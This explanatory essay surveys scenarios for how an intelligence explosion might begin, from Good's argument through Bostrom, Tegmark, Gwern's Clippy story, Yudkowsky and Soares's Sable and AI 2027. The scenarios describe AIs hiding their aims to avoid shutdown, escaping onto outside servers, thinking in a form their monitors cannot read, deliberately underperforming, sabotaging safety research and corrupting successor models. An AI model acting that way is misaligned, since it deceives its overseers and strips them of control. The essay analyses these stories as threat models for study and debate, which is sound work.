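# How an intelligence explosion might begin: the standard scenarios, and why researchers tell vivid stories about a beginning they cannot predict

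## What the beginning of an intelligence explosion means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones, so that AI progress speeds up sharply. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. People who expect such a process mostly agree that it would lead to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They agree much less about its initial trajectory, which includes what starts the loop, where it starts, how fast it runs, and what the AI first does in the outside world. Many of them have still described these early stages in detail, and some say as they do so that they don't believe the details.

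In August 2013, Rob Bensinger posted *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The post listed twenty short texts for intelligent newcomers, most of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Bensinger added twelve questions that he wanted someone to answer in a better short article. In one, he asked for the most plausible scenario for how an intelligence explosion will "initially go", and why.

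"I don't think anybody knows enough to answer this question with any certainty," a commenter wrote. Bensinger evidently wrote the reply, since it explains the purpose of the question. He agreed, then said that people in his circle tell a standard story mainly because it "helps make the risks more concrete and vivid", whether or not events would begin that way. As a recent example, he quoted Yudkowsky's *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), in which a superintelligence orders proteins by email and eventually develops nanotechnology. Bensinger wanted somebody to flesh out that story, or one like it, and defend it briefly, to "change people's go-to envisioned scenario to something fast and brutal".

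Someone can be fairly confident of an outcome without knowing the path to it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of MIRI, relied on this in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, where they declined to build on "detailed storytelling" and compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can happen by many different routes. A biologist could expect eyes to evolve on a planet full of animals without knowing which animal would get them first.

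But Bensinger wanted the story to change readers' expectations about speed as well as make the risk vivid. Elsewhere in the thread he called a hard takeoff "significantly likelier" than a soft one. (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence; "hard" means fast, and the forum's slang for it is FOOM.) So he stood by the story's speed but not its steps. For the date, he instead suggested telling newcomers that nobody really knows, that general AI this century would be no huge surprise, and that its absence after 300 years would be one. That is a rough probability distribution, which is easy enough to give for a date because a date is one number. The beginning of an intelligence explosion has many parts that depend on each other, and I suspect nobody in the thread would have known how to write down a distribution over those.

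### Good's argument, and what it is that improves

All of these stories rest on the same argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The better machine would also be a better designer, so it could produce a still better machine, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind. Good thought this explosion would "unquestionably" follow. As the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observes, Good left the repetition implicit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells it out as a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third.

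Good's argument settles little about how an intelligence explosion would begin. It starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it doesn't explain how people would build one. It also doesn't specify how long each round of redesign would take. And repetition alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. If the first redesign adds one unit of capability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but the total gain never exceeds two units. The argument therefore needs another premise about how the size of the gains changes from round to round.

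The feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement. The "self" in the name has misled many people. In the older, narrower picture, a single program, a "seed AI", redesigns itself or its successors. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. The AI researcher François Chollet described an AI slightly past human problem-solving ability that starts designing better AIs and overtakes humanity by orders of magnitude in a short time. In a 2017 reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted this description as more or less what he had meant, and added that he would now speak more generally of "capability gain".

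Ord uses the term much more broadly. In his usage, it applies whether humans still do almost all of the AI research or AI does all of it. The AI may improve its own files or build a new system. The gains may explode, speed up progress by a fixed multiple, or fizzle out.

In this broad sense, the thing that improves can be a whole laboratory, including its staff, code, chips and AI models. The models help the staff produce the next models, which then help with the ones after. No program has to rewrite itself, and the loop doesn't strictly need AI. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*), the economist Robin Hanson used the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart as one of his examples. Engelbart's team built tools partly to get better at building tools. Hanson's point was that a group can improve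 its own means of improvement and still get ordinary results, as Engelbart's team did.

Under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Ord's minor examples go back to 2016 and include AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks, AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and AI that helped write code for new AI systems. For an explosion to start, this loop must also feed on itself strongly enough that AI's own contributions drive the acceleration of AI research, over and above the extra people and chips that companies keep adding. That may happen gradually, with no identifiable starting day.

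### Two beginnings

I'll call that point, whether sharp or blurred, the acceleration. The stories tend to conflate it with a different event, which I'll call the break. The break is the first time an AI acts on the outside world against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

The LessWrong exchange is a good example of this blurring. The question was how an intelligence explosion would initially go, but the passage quoted in reply opens with a superintelligence that already exists and is choosing its fastest route to power in the physical world. The passage describes the break and leaves out the acceleration that came before it.

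In Good's account, the explosion follows from the machine's ability, and whether the machine obeys is a separate question. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so he was recommending that people build one. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

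AI research can accelerate without AI systems breaking from human control. A company's systems could do most of its research, do it faster every month, and follow instructions throughout. Ord gives several reasons to worry even then. Capabilities could outrun safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. A lead of a few months over a rival would matter much more, making a winner-take-all result more likely. Ord also mentions a borderline case in which a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupts all of its successors. This is an act against human wishes, but it happens inside the laboratory, and the outside world might see nothing of it for some time.

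The break can also come without the acceleration. A commenter under Bensinger's post warned him against conflating the two, and argued that an AI far less capable than the one in the usual story is "probably smart enough to navigate corporate red tape or manipulate a team of researchers". Another commenter made the same point, that AI can be dangerous without recursive self-improvement, under *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong post on the opposite side of the question. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can lose control of systems that do not surpass humans in every domain, if those systems run at sufficient scale or influence important decisions.

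Bensinger's critic used three probabilities to explain the problem with tying AI risk to hard takeoff: P1 that strong general AI arrives, P2 that it then goes through a hard takeoff, and P3 that a strong AI is destructive. A newcomer who hears the standard story has to accept P1 × P2 × P3. If AI can be destructive without a takeoff, P1 × P3 is enough to justify worrying, and the newcomer has one fewer strange idea to accept. The critic thought this held even if P2 is very close to 1, because the problem is how much the listener has to understand, and the takeoff can be introduced later as a reason things would be even worse. Bensinger answered that he would put most of his energy into hard takeoff even if the two kinds of scenario were equally likely. I think the critic has the stronger argument about how to introduce the subject, but it doesn't settle where most of the danger lies. The critic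 acknowledged this by separating "risk awareness" from "risk analysis".

### What an account of the beginning has to settle

Anyone who describes the early course of an intelligence explosion, in a story or an equation, ends up taking a position on at least five questions.

- What starts the loop? Good's answer was a machine that outdoes everyone at everything. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky gave a whole section to the minimal conditions for a spark, and his outline of it, in the LessWrong post *New report* (2013), calls them a "great open uncertainty". He thought Good's condition sufficient but far above what is necessary. That seems right, since a machine needs only to be good at AI research to speed up AI research, and could be hopeless at most other things.
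- Where does it happen? It could be in one program, in one company, or across an economy in which many firms trade improvements with each other. If it's one program, the people who could intervene might fit in a room.
- How fast does it go? There are really two quantities here, the size of the gain in each round and the time a round takes. Training runs, experiments and chip deliveries all take time, however clever the designer.
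- Who notices? People often assume that a slow takeoff is safe because someone could switch the machine off. A commenter under Bensinger's post replied that this is little help if nobody can tell that there's a need to. A fast takeoff has its own version of the problem: with bigger jumps between one model and the next, Ord notes, society loses the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems.
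- What happens outside first? It might be mass unemployment, a scientific breakthrough, a crime, or nothing visible.

The *Anti-FAQ* is most explicit on the last question. Yudkowsky wrote there that if machine intelligence rose slowly past the equivalent of IQ 70, 80 and 90, he would defer to Hanson's economic analysis, in which wages at first rise because machines complement human workers and later fall because machines replace them. He doubted this would happen, because new technology takes time to spread through an economy, and that delay would not slow an AI that was rewriting its own source code. He therefore guessed that the explosion would arrive before moderately advanced AI had time to push people out of work. This argument depends heavily on the answers to the earlier questions. If the self-improving system is a laboratory rather than a single program, and each cycle of improvement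 takes months and yields products the laboratory sells, the outside world could change a good deal before any explosion.

Each answer to the five questions also needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each transition in a pathway to catastrophe requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument, because evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. Similarly, good evidence that AI speeds up AI research would help explain what starts the loop, but would reveal almost nothing about what the AI would then do in the outside world.

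### Three uses of a story

People have at least three purposes in telling stories about how an intelligence explosion might begin, and a story that works well for one can be useless for another.

A story can show that something is possible. If someone says that a program on a server couldn't hurt anyone, a storyteller can describe one way it could. The story doesn't have to be likely, but it fails if one of its steps is impossible and no other step could replace it. It is also a mistake to treat such a story as a prediction; Sienicki and Sienicki warn that possibilities of this kind "should not be confused with established forecasts".

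A story can also be a forecast, the author's best guess at what will happen. In that case, the order of events and the dates are part of the claim. The author should say how confident they are, and later events can show that the forecast was wrong.

A story can also help people rehearse decisions. Ord lists restrictions that a government or company might place on recursive self-improvement, including limits on the monthly increase in capability and enforced pauses when systems reach set levels. Planners can use a scenario to work out who would measure the monthly increase, who would have the authority to call a pause, and what they would do if a rival were eight weeks behind. The exercise can expose a gap in the plan even if the real sequence of events is quite different, just as a fire drill is useful even when no one knows which room will burn. Some exercise of this kind is hard to avoid,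 because people have to make decisions despite the uncertainty. A funder who puts nothing into safety research because the future is unknowable is in effect assuming that the research can wait.

People who tell these stories seldom say which use they intend, and they may intend more than one. Yudkowsky introduces the protein story in the *Anti-FAQ* as a "concrete illustration", so it serves to show what is possible. In the same short text, he also forecasts that the explosion will come before mass unemployment, and he marks this as his own guess. Bensinger's reply mixes the two uses within a few lines. He grants that the story may not be how an explosion begins, and then wants it to replace whatever beginning his readers had expected.

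## Stories in which a single system improves itself

In the oldest stories about an intelligence explosion, the whole feedback loop happens inside one program, called the seed AI. People write the first version. The program then searches its own code for a change that would make it better at finding such changes, makes that change, and repeats the process.

A seed AI works only under fairly strong engineering assumptions. The program must be able to read and edit whatever makes it intelligent, its edits must improve it without new chips or long experiments, and there must be plenty of good edits left to find. If so, a round of improvement might take minutes, on a computer that nobody is watching. The first assumption suited the hand-written software people imagined in the 1990s. It suits a modern neural network much less well, because training stores the network's abilities in billions of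 numbers that even its makers can barely interpret. Later storytellers had to find another mechanism for self-improvement, though they changed surprisingly little else.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky (2008) told the best-known of these stories in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person works out how to predict the shape into which a protein folds. Because a protein's shape largely determines what it does, the AI can now design molecules. It orders some by email from commercial laboratories and gets an unwitting person to combine them into a crude molecular machine. It uses that machine to build better ones, until it has nanotechnology, meaning machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule and can copy itself. Yudkowsky imagined about a week passing between the solution of the folding problem and the finished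 technology, which at the AI's speed is more than 19,000 years of thought. He called the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and supposed that with so much time even he might come up with a better plan.

The 2013 version in the *Anti-FAQ* has nearly the same plot, but Yudkowsky uses it to make a point about economics. He argues that a superintelligence would look for the fastest route to power over the physical world, rather than sit in Goldman Sachs's basement and trade stocks for its owners. Earning money would slow it down, and an AI that could rearrange atoms wouldn't need customers.

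Both versions describe the break but not the acceleration. The reader never learns who built the AI, what set off its improvement, or how long that took, and no human in either story notices anything.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described the missing stages in *Superintelligence* (2014), which also retells the protein story in a boxed section. His takeover scenario has four phases. Productivity Readers, a reading blog, includes three of them in its chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020).

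1. Before the critical point, researchers build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it. The AI's share of that work grows.
2. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI overtakes its programmers at designing AI, and an intelligence explosion follows. By the end of it, the system is strongly superintelligent.
3. In the covert preparation phase, the AI works out a robust plan for its long-term goals. It may hide its intentions from the programmers so that they don't shut it down. If they have kept it off the internet, it may talk or hack its way on.
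4. In the overt implementation phase, the AI has become strong enough to do without secrecy and pursues its goals openly. Humans notice at this point, if they have not noticed before.

Bostrom gives the phases no dates. Elsewhere in the book he sorts takeoffs by length. *The Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on a personal site, lists his categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one and decades for a slow one. The four phases could in principle run at any of these speeds, but a longer second phase makes the third harder, because the programmers have more time to see what is happening.

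He makes only limited claims for the scenario. He thinks one can conclude a good deal about the outcome "without knowing anything about the detailed means", provided the superintelligence has no intellectual peers and nobody has arranged effective safety measures in advance. In his view, a concrete scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could achieve its goals, because the superintelligence might find a shorter path than any a human has thought of.

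The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a seed AI that stays obedient. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a large technology company, builds Prometheus, an AI that is mediocre at most things but very good at programming AI systems. They start it on a Friday morning, keep it off the internet, and let it redesign itself. By nightfall they are using its tenth version to do small paid jobs on an online marketplace. Prometheus then makes animated films, and later designs products that front companies sell. The team decides against selling computer games because Prometheus might use the game code to escape. They later use the profits to buy news channels and political influence, and by the end of the story they effectively run the world.

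Tegmark's plot has the acceleration without the break, and it is the only one here in which the outside world changes a lot during the process. People see the films, products and news channels but don't know that one AI is behind them all, because the Omegas keep it secret. Whether a group could keep that secret for so long depends on people rather than on AI. Later in the book, Tegmark tells variants in which Prometheus escapes from the team, in one by exploiting the grief of a team member whose wife has died. He ends that chapter by admitting that nobody knows what would happen after humanity built human-level AI, and says he has therefore set out a broad range of scenarios.

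### Protein folding without an explosion

One detail of the protein story has since largely come true. In November 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicted protein shapes in a blind international test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. This largely solved the structure prediction problem for most single proteins. By 2022 the company had published predictions for over 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold 2's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

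AlphaFold is a narrow tool. It learned from protein structures that experimenters had collected over about fifty years, and it can't do AI research or write an email. It neither came from an intelligence explosion nor started one. Yudkowsky had timed his week from when a "fast intelligence" could first solve the folding problem, but the problem could be solved without any such intelligence.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson in a 2022 post, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He recalled critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and remarked that this objection had become less common since AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold does show that the step was feasible, and with far less than a superintelligence. But in the 2008 story, the AI gained its first advantage over humanity because it alone could predict protein structures. Today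 any biologist can use AlphaFold, as can anyone whose job is to defend against misuse of biology, so an AI would need to get its advantage from a later step. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also much easier than designing a new set of proteins that work together as a machine.

The scientific objections concern the later steps. *grey goo is unlikely*, a post on LessWrong, discusses an argument that the chemist Richard Smalley made in 2003 against Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology. A machine can't just pick up a reactive atom and set it down like a brick. Other atoms have to surround it and steer the reaction, and the tool that does this needs to be "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes generally work in water. Smalley argued that a builder limited to chemistry in water can't make many of the hard, dry materials that supposedly give nanotechnology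 its power, while a builder working outside water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists don't have. Yudkowsky's plot starts with proteins and ends with diamond-like machines, so it has to get from chemistry in water to those dry materials, a step the 2013 version covers in one sentence.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, reviewed the experimental record in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) and put questions to Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who has worked on assembling structures atom by atom. Experimenters can move single atoms on a surface under carefully controlled conditions, but nobody has built anything like a working diamond machine that way, and titotal doubted that an AI could do so on a short timescale. The post deals with only one proposed weapon, and titotal has said that it does not refute AI risk as a whole.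 Popular pictures probably make the technology seem closer than it is. Ball, in *Ubiquitous images of nanobots are 20,000 leagues from reality*, describes an award-winning image of a tiny robot injecting a drug, so realistic that many viewers have doubtless assumed such devices exist.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, answer by pointing to living things. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* presents organisms as marvels of nanometre-scale engineering, and so as a guide to what a smarter designer might manage. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* describes algae as, in effect, solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, and notes that trees make building material largely out of air. MIRI expects a superintelligence to do better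 than biology, but thinks that matching it would be enough to displace humans, even without the diamond machines.

The reply works against the claim that physics forbids tiny self-copying machines, since algae are such machines. It is a weaker answer to titotal, who doubts the schedule, because evolution took billions of years to produce algae. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the time needed as a separate question. They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than humans, and accept that it would still have to spend some time on physical experiments. Faster thinking would shorten the design work but not the chemical reactions. The disagreement is therefore about how many rounds of trial and error the AI would need in the laboratory, and nobody has a good way to estimate that for a technology that doesn't exist. A schedule of one week looks very hard to defend. A commenter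 under *For FAI*, an older LessWrong post on whether nanotechnology makes a good example, would drop the detail, since nanotechnology is only one of a dozen technologies that an AI might use.

### Escaping first and exploding later

By the 2020s, stories of this kind had to start from neural networks. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern tried to imagine a hard takeoff that relied only on known kinds of networks and known effects of scale.

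In one story, a researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine overnight experiment and goes out drinking. In the experiment, an outer program breeds learning algorithms and keeps the ones that score best. The run is small enough to escape a legal reporting requirement. At about three in the morning, the system, HQU, suddenly becomes more capable, which appears in the logs as a small bump, and it forms the idea that it is an agent in a world. Its training text includes an old web page about Clippy, an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, and HQU notices that its own situation resembles Clippy's. It thinks it is very unlikely to be Clippy, but Clippy's reward would be so large that even a tiny probability begins to affect its choices.

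HQU then copies itself onto a badly secured outside server. About a day has passed by this point. Over the next week, the escaped system steals cryptocurrency, rents computers with the proceeds, finds a flaw in widely used software, and spreads to a billion devices. It uses them to train a much larger successor. By the second Friday, Clippy accounts for about 90% of all the computation ever used in the largest AI training runs.

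The researcher spends the week arguing with strangers online. Other people notice trouble several times, but they usually miss the real problem. Traders detect the theft on Saturday, after the money is gone. On Monday a government AI, slowed by the human checks that keep it safe, tells its managers to shut everything down. They run it again in case of a false alarm, and Clippy destroys it in the meantime. A few people realize on Wednesday that an AI is loose, and much of the internet goes offline on Thursday, but by then it is too late.

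Gwern labels the piece fiction and offers it as a way to "stretch your imagination". It cites a lot of real machine learning research, which makes it feel more like an argument than it is. The research supports individual steps in the story, such as abilities appearing abruptly during training, but doesn't show how likely the steps are to occur together. The plot also depends on a great deal of luck at the start.

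In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a slower story about an AI called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on mathematics problems. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better when it runs on more machines, and reasons mostly in long lists of numbers rather than words. In one night it produces more than a trillion of these lists. If each were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them. The video channel AI in Context made its own version of the story, and its list of the differences quotes key passages of the book.

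Galvanic has trained Sable not to try to escape, and has tested its safeguards on earlier models. After an hour, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's thinking has drifted into an internal language that the monitors can't reliably read. Sable realizes that it could accomplish more without its constraints. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it fills its reasoning with thoughts it wants later versions to keep. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back because the proof would draw attention.

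After its escape, Sable tampers with a smaller model that Galvanic is making from it, and builds a specialist version of itself for biomedicine. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts that Sable later releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, expecting people to turn to AI for cures. The story reaches full superintelligence only in the next chapter. Sable's escape comes well before most of the acceleration, as the escape does in Gwern's story.

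*Resources for Part II* says the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction", because every added detail makes that exact path less likely. *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that the authors started the story as soon as possible because a near future is much easier to write, and it describes the result as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself and skipped straight to superintelligence. They considered that entirely plausible but thought it would read badly. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the particular technologies at the end of the book speculative. The authors are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of what physics allows.

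### What the plots have in common

| Story | What starts the loop | Where | How fast | First act outside | When humans notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein story | Untold | Untold | A week from protein folding to nanotechnology | Orders molecules by email | Untold |
| Bostrom's phases | The AI overtakes its programmers at AI design | One project | Rapid, but undated | Hides its aims and seeks internet access | Once it no longer needs secrecy |
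| Omega Team | An AI built to program AI | A secret team in one company | Ten versions in a day, then a long business phase | Paid online work, on human orders | They see the products but not the source |
| Clippy | A lucky jump in a training run, then stolen computers | One laboratory, then a billion devices | About a week | Copies itself out and steals money | A few people do, on the Wednesday |
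| Sable | A run with a new training method | One company's data centre | Sixteen hours, then a deliberately slow expansion | Escapes and spreads | They seek its help without knowing the cause |

In all five stories, one system leads, something important stays secret, and the decisive steps happen quickly. All but Tegmark's are set in a world much like the author's own. These features come from different assumptions about how AI works, though they seem to belong together.

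These stories move fast because they assume that each improvement requires no slow step. A seed AI is assumed to need only better code. Clippy, the system in Gwern's story, can't improve fast on its original hardware, so it steals more. By the story's estimate, ten times the computing power might raise its chance of winning some contest from just 50% to 75%, a modest gain. Clippy gets a large effect only because it multiplies its computing power by more than 10,000 within days. Sable gets its head start from a training method that nobody has used before. If improving a system instead takes months of training and experiments, all of these plots slow down.

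A single leader requires a large jump that rivals can't quickly copy. The AI in Context video drops the book's idea of one mind that gets better as it spreads over more machines. The video's Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of current language models and runs as many separate copies. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the 80,000 Hours page that accompanies the video, lists the changes. The video's makers wanted to show that the danger might not need a major breakthrough in design, and the plot still works without one. But the copies now act as one only if they all want the same thing and trust each other, whereas the book's Sable is unified by its architecture.

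To act in secret, the AI must have aims that differ from its developers' and understand its situation well enough to know that it should hide them. MIRI's page lists covert action among the likelier features of a takeover because an AI that isn't yet sure of winning has nothing to gain by causing alarm. The developers must also be unable to read the AI's thoughts, which is why Gwern has the standard tools for interpreting networks fail and why Sable thinks in numbers. The video's version of Sable reasons in words, which in principle gives its overseers a much better chance of catching it. In the Omega story, the AI hides nothing from its makers, and only the humans keep secrets.

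The world in these stories is familiar partly because a short takeoff leaves little time for anything else to change. In Sable's case, the writers say the familiar setting is also a convenience, and they list other openings that would look quite different. In one, language models stop improving, and researchers find a better algorithm only after a decade of tinkering. In another, there is no breakthrough and no single leader. AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch problems as they come up, and on an ordinary day the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they coordinate. The world in that opening has changed a great deal by the time anything goes wrong.

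### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, thinks the old picture is roughly right, and unlike the other authors, he argues for it as the outcome he expects. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a small group to develop a new kind of AI that goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years. He thinks almost nobody would notice beforehand. He concedes that the great majority of people in AI safety disagree, and that the scenario has become a joke to many of them.

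His reasons depend on the premise that large language models will never become superintelligent and that some other algorithm will. He takes the human brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. The brain's basic design fits in a small genome, and it let people learn to farm, do mathematics and build rockets, though evolution had not prepared them for any of these. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He guesses that training a human-level system with it would take about one gaming graphics card, or roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022.

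Byrnes then asks how much work would remain once the new method did anything impressive, and guesses 0 to 30 person-years. He estimates that the same stage takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company automates its own research. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A system that learns more as a brain does would have to start from nothing, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. For a long time it would be worse than existing language models, so nobody would deploy it. Byrnes sees no reason why a system that could reach human level would stop there.

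Most of the standard features follow from this without a seed AI. There is one leader because a small group gets there first and needs little money. The world looks familiar because no weaker version was worth selling. The group doesn't have to hide because nobody is interested in its work. Byrnes explains the speed with a formula from Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). Growth is fast in stories about self-improvement because the effort surges, whereas Byrnes attributes it to low difficulty. He thinks AI could also speed up its own development, but this would only shorten an already short period, because the dangerous part would mostly be over by the time AI was good enough at research to do so.

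A long comment under the post disputes the idea that AI would jump from irrelevance to superintelligence. The commenter argues that people will have a clumsy form of a new algorithm before they have an efficient one. They will run it on enormous clusters, combine it with language models, and train it on human examples, because these give useful results sooner. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either. One could explain the core of today's language models in about thirty pages, yet the models took years of research to develop. The commenter also argues that the Go example supports the opposite conclusion. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best human probably took 30 to 300 times more computation.

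That last figure weakens Byrnes's argument less than it might seem to. If human level really needs only one graphics card, then 300 times as much is a cluster that many companies could rent for a few weeks. The point about clumsy early versions is a stronger objection, because it applies even if Byrnes is right about both the brain and language models. Byrnes had already argued that a smooth takeoff needs some bottleneck that keeps the new method below superintelligence for years while still letting it do impressive things, and that he can't see what this would be. The commenter proposes that the bottleneck could be the slow work of improving an algorithm that starts out a thousand times less efficient than the brain until it matches the brain. During that time, the people with the most chips would have the best version. The commenter therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone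 could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster will have built a system that automates large parts of AI research.

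## Stories in which a company automates its own research

Most researchers who describe an intelligence explosion today expect, much as that commenter did, that it will begin in a company that has many chips and hands more and more of its research to AI. In this scenario, the whole laboratory improves rather than a single program.

This story requires fewer odd assumptions than the seed AI story. Engineers can train a better neural network without understanding the numbers inside the old one, and AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, so automating their work doesn't require inventing robots first. But experiments and training runs are slow, so the writer has to decide how much AI speeds up research. As a result, these stories contain far more figures than the older ones.

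### A year inside OpenBrain

The most detailed version is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, which published it. *AI 2027* follows, almost month by month, an invented company called OpenBrain whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The authors present the scenario as their best guess. At publication, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human-level general ability, though their median dates were somewhat later.

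*AI 2027* tracks the feedback loop with one number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the fictional company OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take. It covers only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of AI progress. The rest comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve only about five times as fast. The dates and multipliers below come from *AI 2027* and, for June to September, from the copy of it that a reader named Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

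| Date in the story | Newest system | Speed-up of algorithmic research | Position of the human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | They manage it like a scatterbrained employee |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Each of them manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | They leave the coding to AI but still choose what to study |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 times | Most can't usefully contribute |
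| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 in preparation | 25 times | AI now plainly dominates the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | They can barely follow the work |

OpenBrain starts the loop on purpose. It trains Agent-1 to be especially good at AI research because it wants to stay ahead of its American rivals and of DeepCent, an invented Chinese company. Agent-2 never quite finishes training, because OpenBrain updates it every day with data that the previous day's version produced. This matters to the plot because a company that had to train a new model from scratch for each improvement would spend much of 2027 waiting for training to finish.

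Two inventions in March lead to Agent-3. One lets the AI think and remember in long lists of numbers instead of words, much as Sable does. The other is a training cycle that OpenBrain repeats: it lets a model use a lot of computation on a problem, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model to produce answers that good without the extra computation. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at Go this way, and OpenBrain now applies the method to coding.

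In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which *AI 2027* equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. That is the labour of 1.5 million coders, but it makes algorithmic research only four times faster, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for them to finish. By September, OpenBrain has only 300,000 copies, thinking at about fifty times human speed, yet research is now fifty times faster than it would be without AI. Most of that increase has to come from AI learning to judge which research is worth doing, a skill that *AI 2027* describes as harder to train than coding.

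The human researchers stop contributing while they can still understand the work. In June, the best of them still have useful ideas, but the AIs often reply that they tested the same idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Removing the humans altogether would halve the pace of research. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and its staff have begun to talk about all the copies of Agent-4 as one person.

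In the story, junior programmers struggle to find work in 2026, and Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. In July, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 and announces that it has achieved general AI. But the public sees only older or weaker systems. When OpenBrain first holds back Agent-2, about 200 employees, 50 government officials and several spies have full knowledge of it.

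Agent-4 is the first system in the story that works against its makers. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks far more reliably than honesty, and it comes to treat OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design its successor, Agent-5, as long as it seems trustworthy, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. This is close to Ord's borderline case of an AI that corrupts its successors, so the break with its makers happens inside the laboratory, more than a year after research began to accelerate. The safety team catches Agent-4 partly because it does better at some safety research when they disrupt it with random noise, which suggests it had been putting effort into sabotage. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

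In October, a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 arrives in November and wins the trust of nearly everyone in power, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost all humans with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down and brings in outside experts. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent systems, and humans stay in control. The same acceleration leads to both endings. Two of the ten members changing their votes would have reversed the majority, so the story gives very little reason to expect either ending.

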